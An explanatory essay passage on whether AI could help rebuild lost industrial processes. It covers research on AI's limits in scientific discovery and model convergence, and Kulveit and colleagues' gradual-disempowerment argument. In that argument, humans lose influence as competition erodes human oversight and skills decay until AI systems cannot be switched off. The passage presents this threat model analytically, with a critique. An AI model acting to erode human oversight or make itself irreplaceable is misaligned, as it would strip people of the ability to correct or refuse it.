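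Bisht and colleagues argue that current AI systems are not built to make scientific discoveries by themselves. The systems learn from published papers, which leave out failed attempts and the unwritten adjustments that make a method work. Laboratories that tried to build the laser from the literature failed because of the same gaps. Bisht and colleagues do not dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. But an attempt to make a new material can take months, and the result needs interpreting.

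Their argument counts less against rebuilding than against discovery. They accept that AI does well when people have clearly stated the problem and set the constraints in advance. People who want to recover a lost process usually know what the product should be and that somebody once made it. AI will therefore probably make many processes easier to rebuild, especially where a good simulator or a quick test exists.

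This kind of recovery still requires an available, capable AI system and people who can tell whether its answer is right. Copying the weights also copies their errors. Asking another company's model for a second opinion may help less than expected. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers the same open-ended scientific questions in two fields and found that the models converged on similar hypotheses.

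### Why dependence could matter for society as a whole

For a single plant, relying on AI to repair AI may be no worse than relying on the electricity grid. Kulveit and colleagues examine what happens when most of society does it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. A government that depends on its citizens' work, taxes and military service has to take some account of what they want. If AI can do the work, that pressure weakens, and people may also find it harder to steer these systems deliberately.

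In Kulveit and colleagues' account, humans can lose influence gradually, without a sudden takeover. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment", and the shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

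Practical know-how affects how much influence people could keep. If a city's engineers can still run its water supply without AI, even at a higher cost, the city can refuse a vendor's terms or switch off a system that serves it badly. Without those engineers, switching off the system would mean going without water, so residents could vote for a change that nobody could carry out.

The argument is theoretical and concerns the future. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American economic output has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, despite a great deal of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may replace human thought across almost all tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption.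 Preserving know-how would also not be enough to prevent the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Engineers who can run the water supply at twice the cost give the city a fallback in an emergency, but they have little bargaining power over their jobs while the AI is working well.
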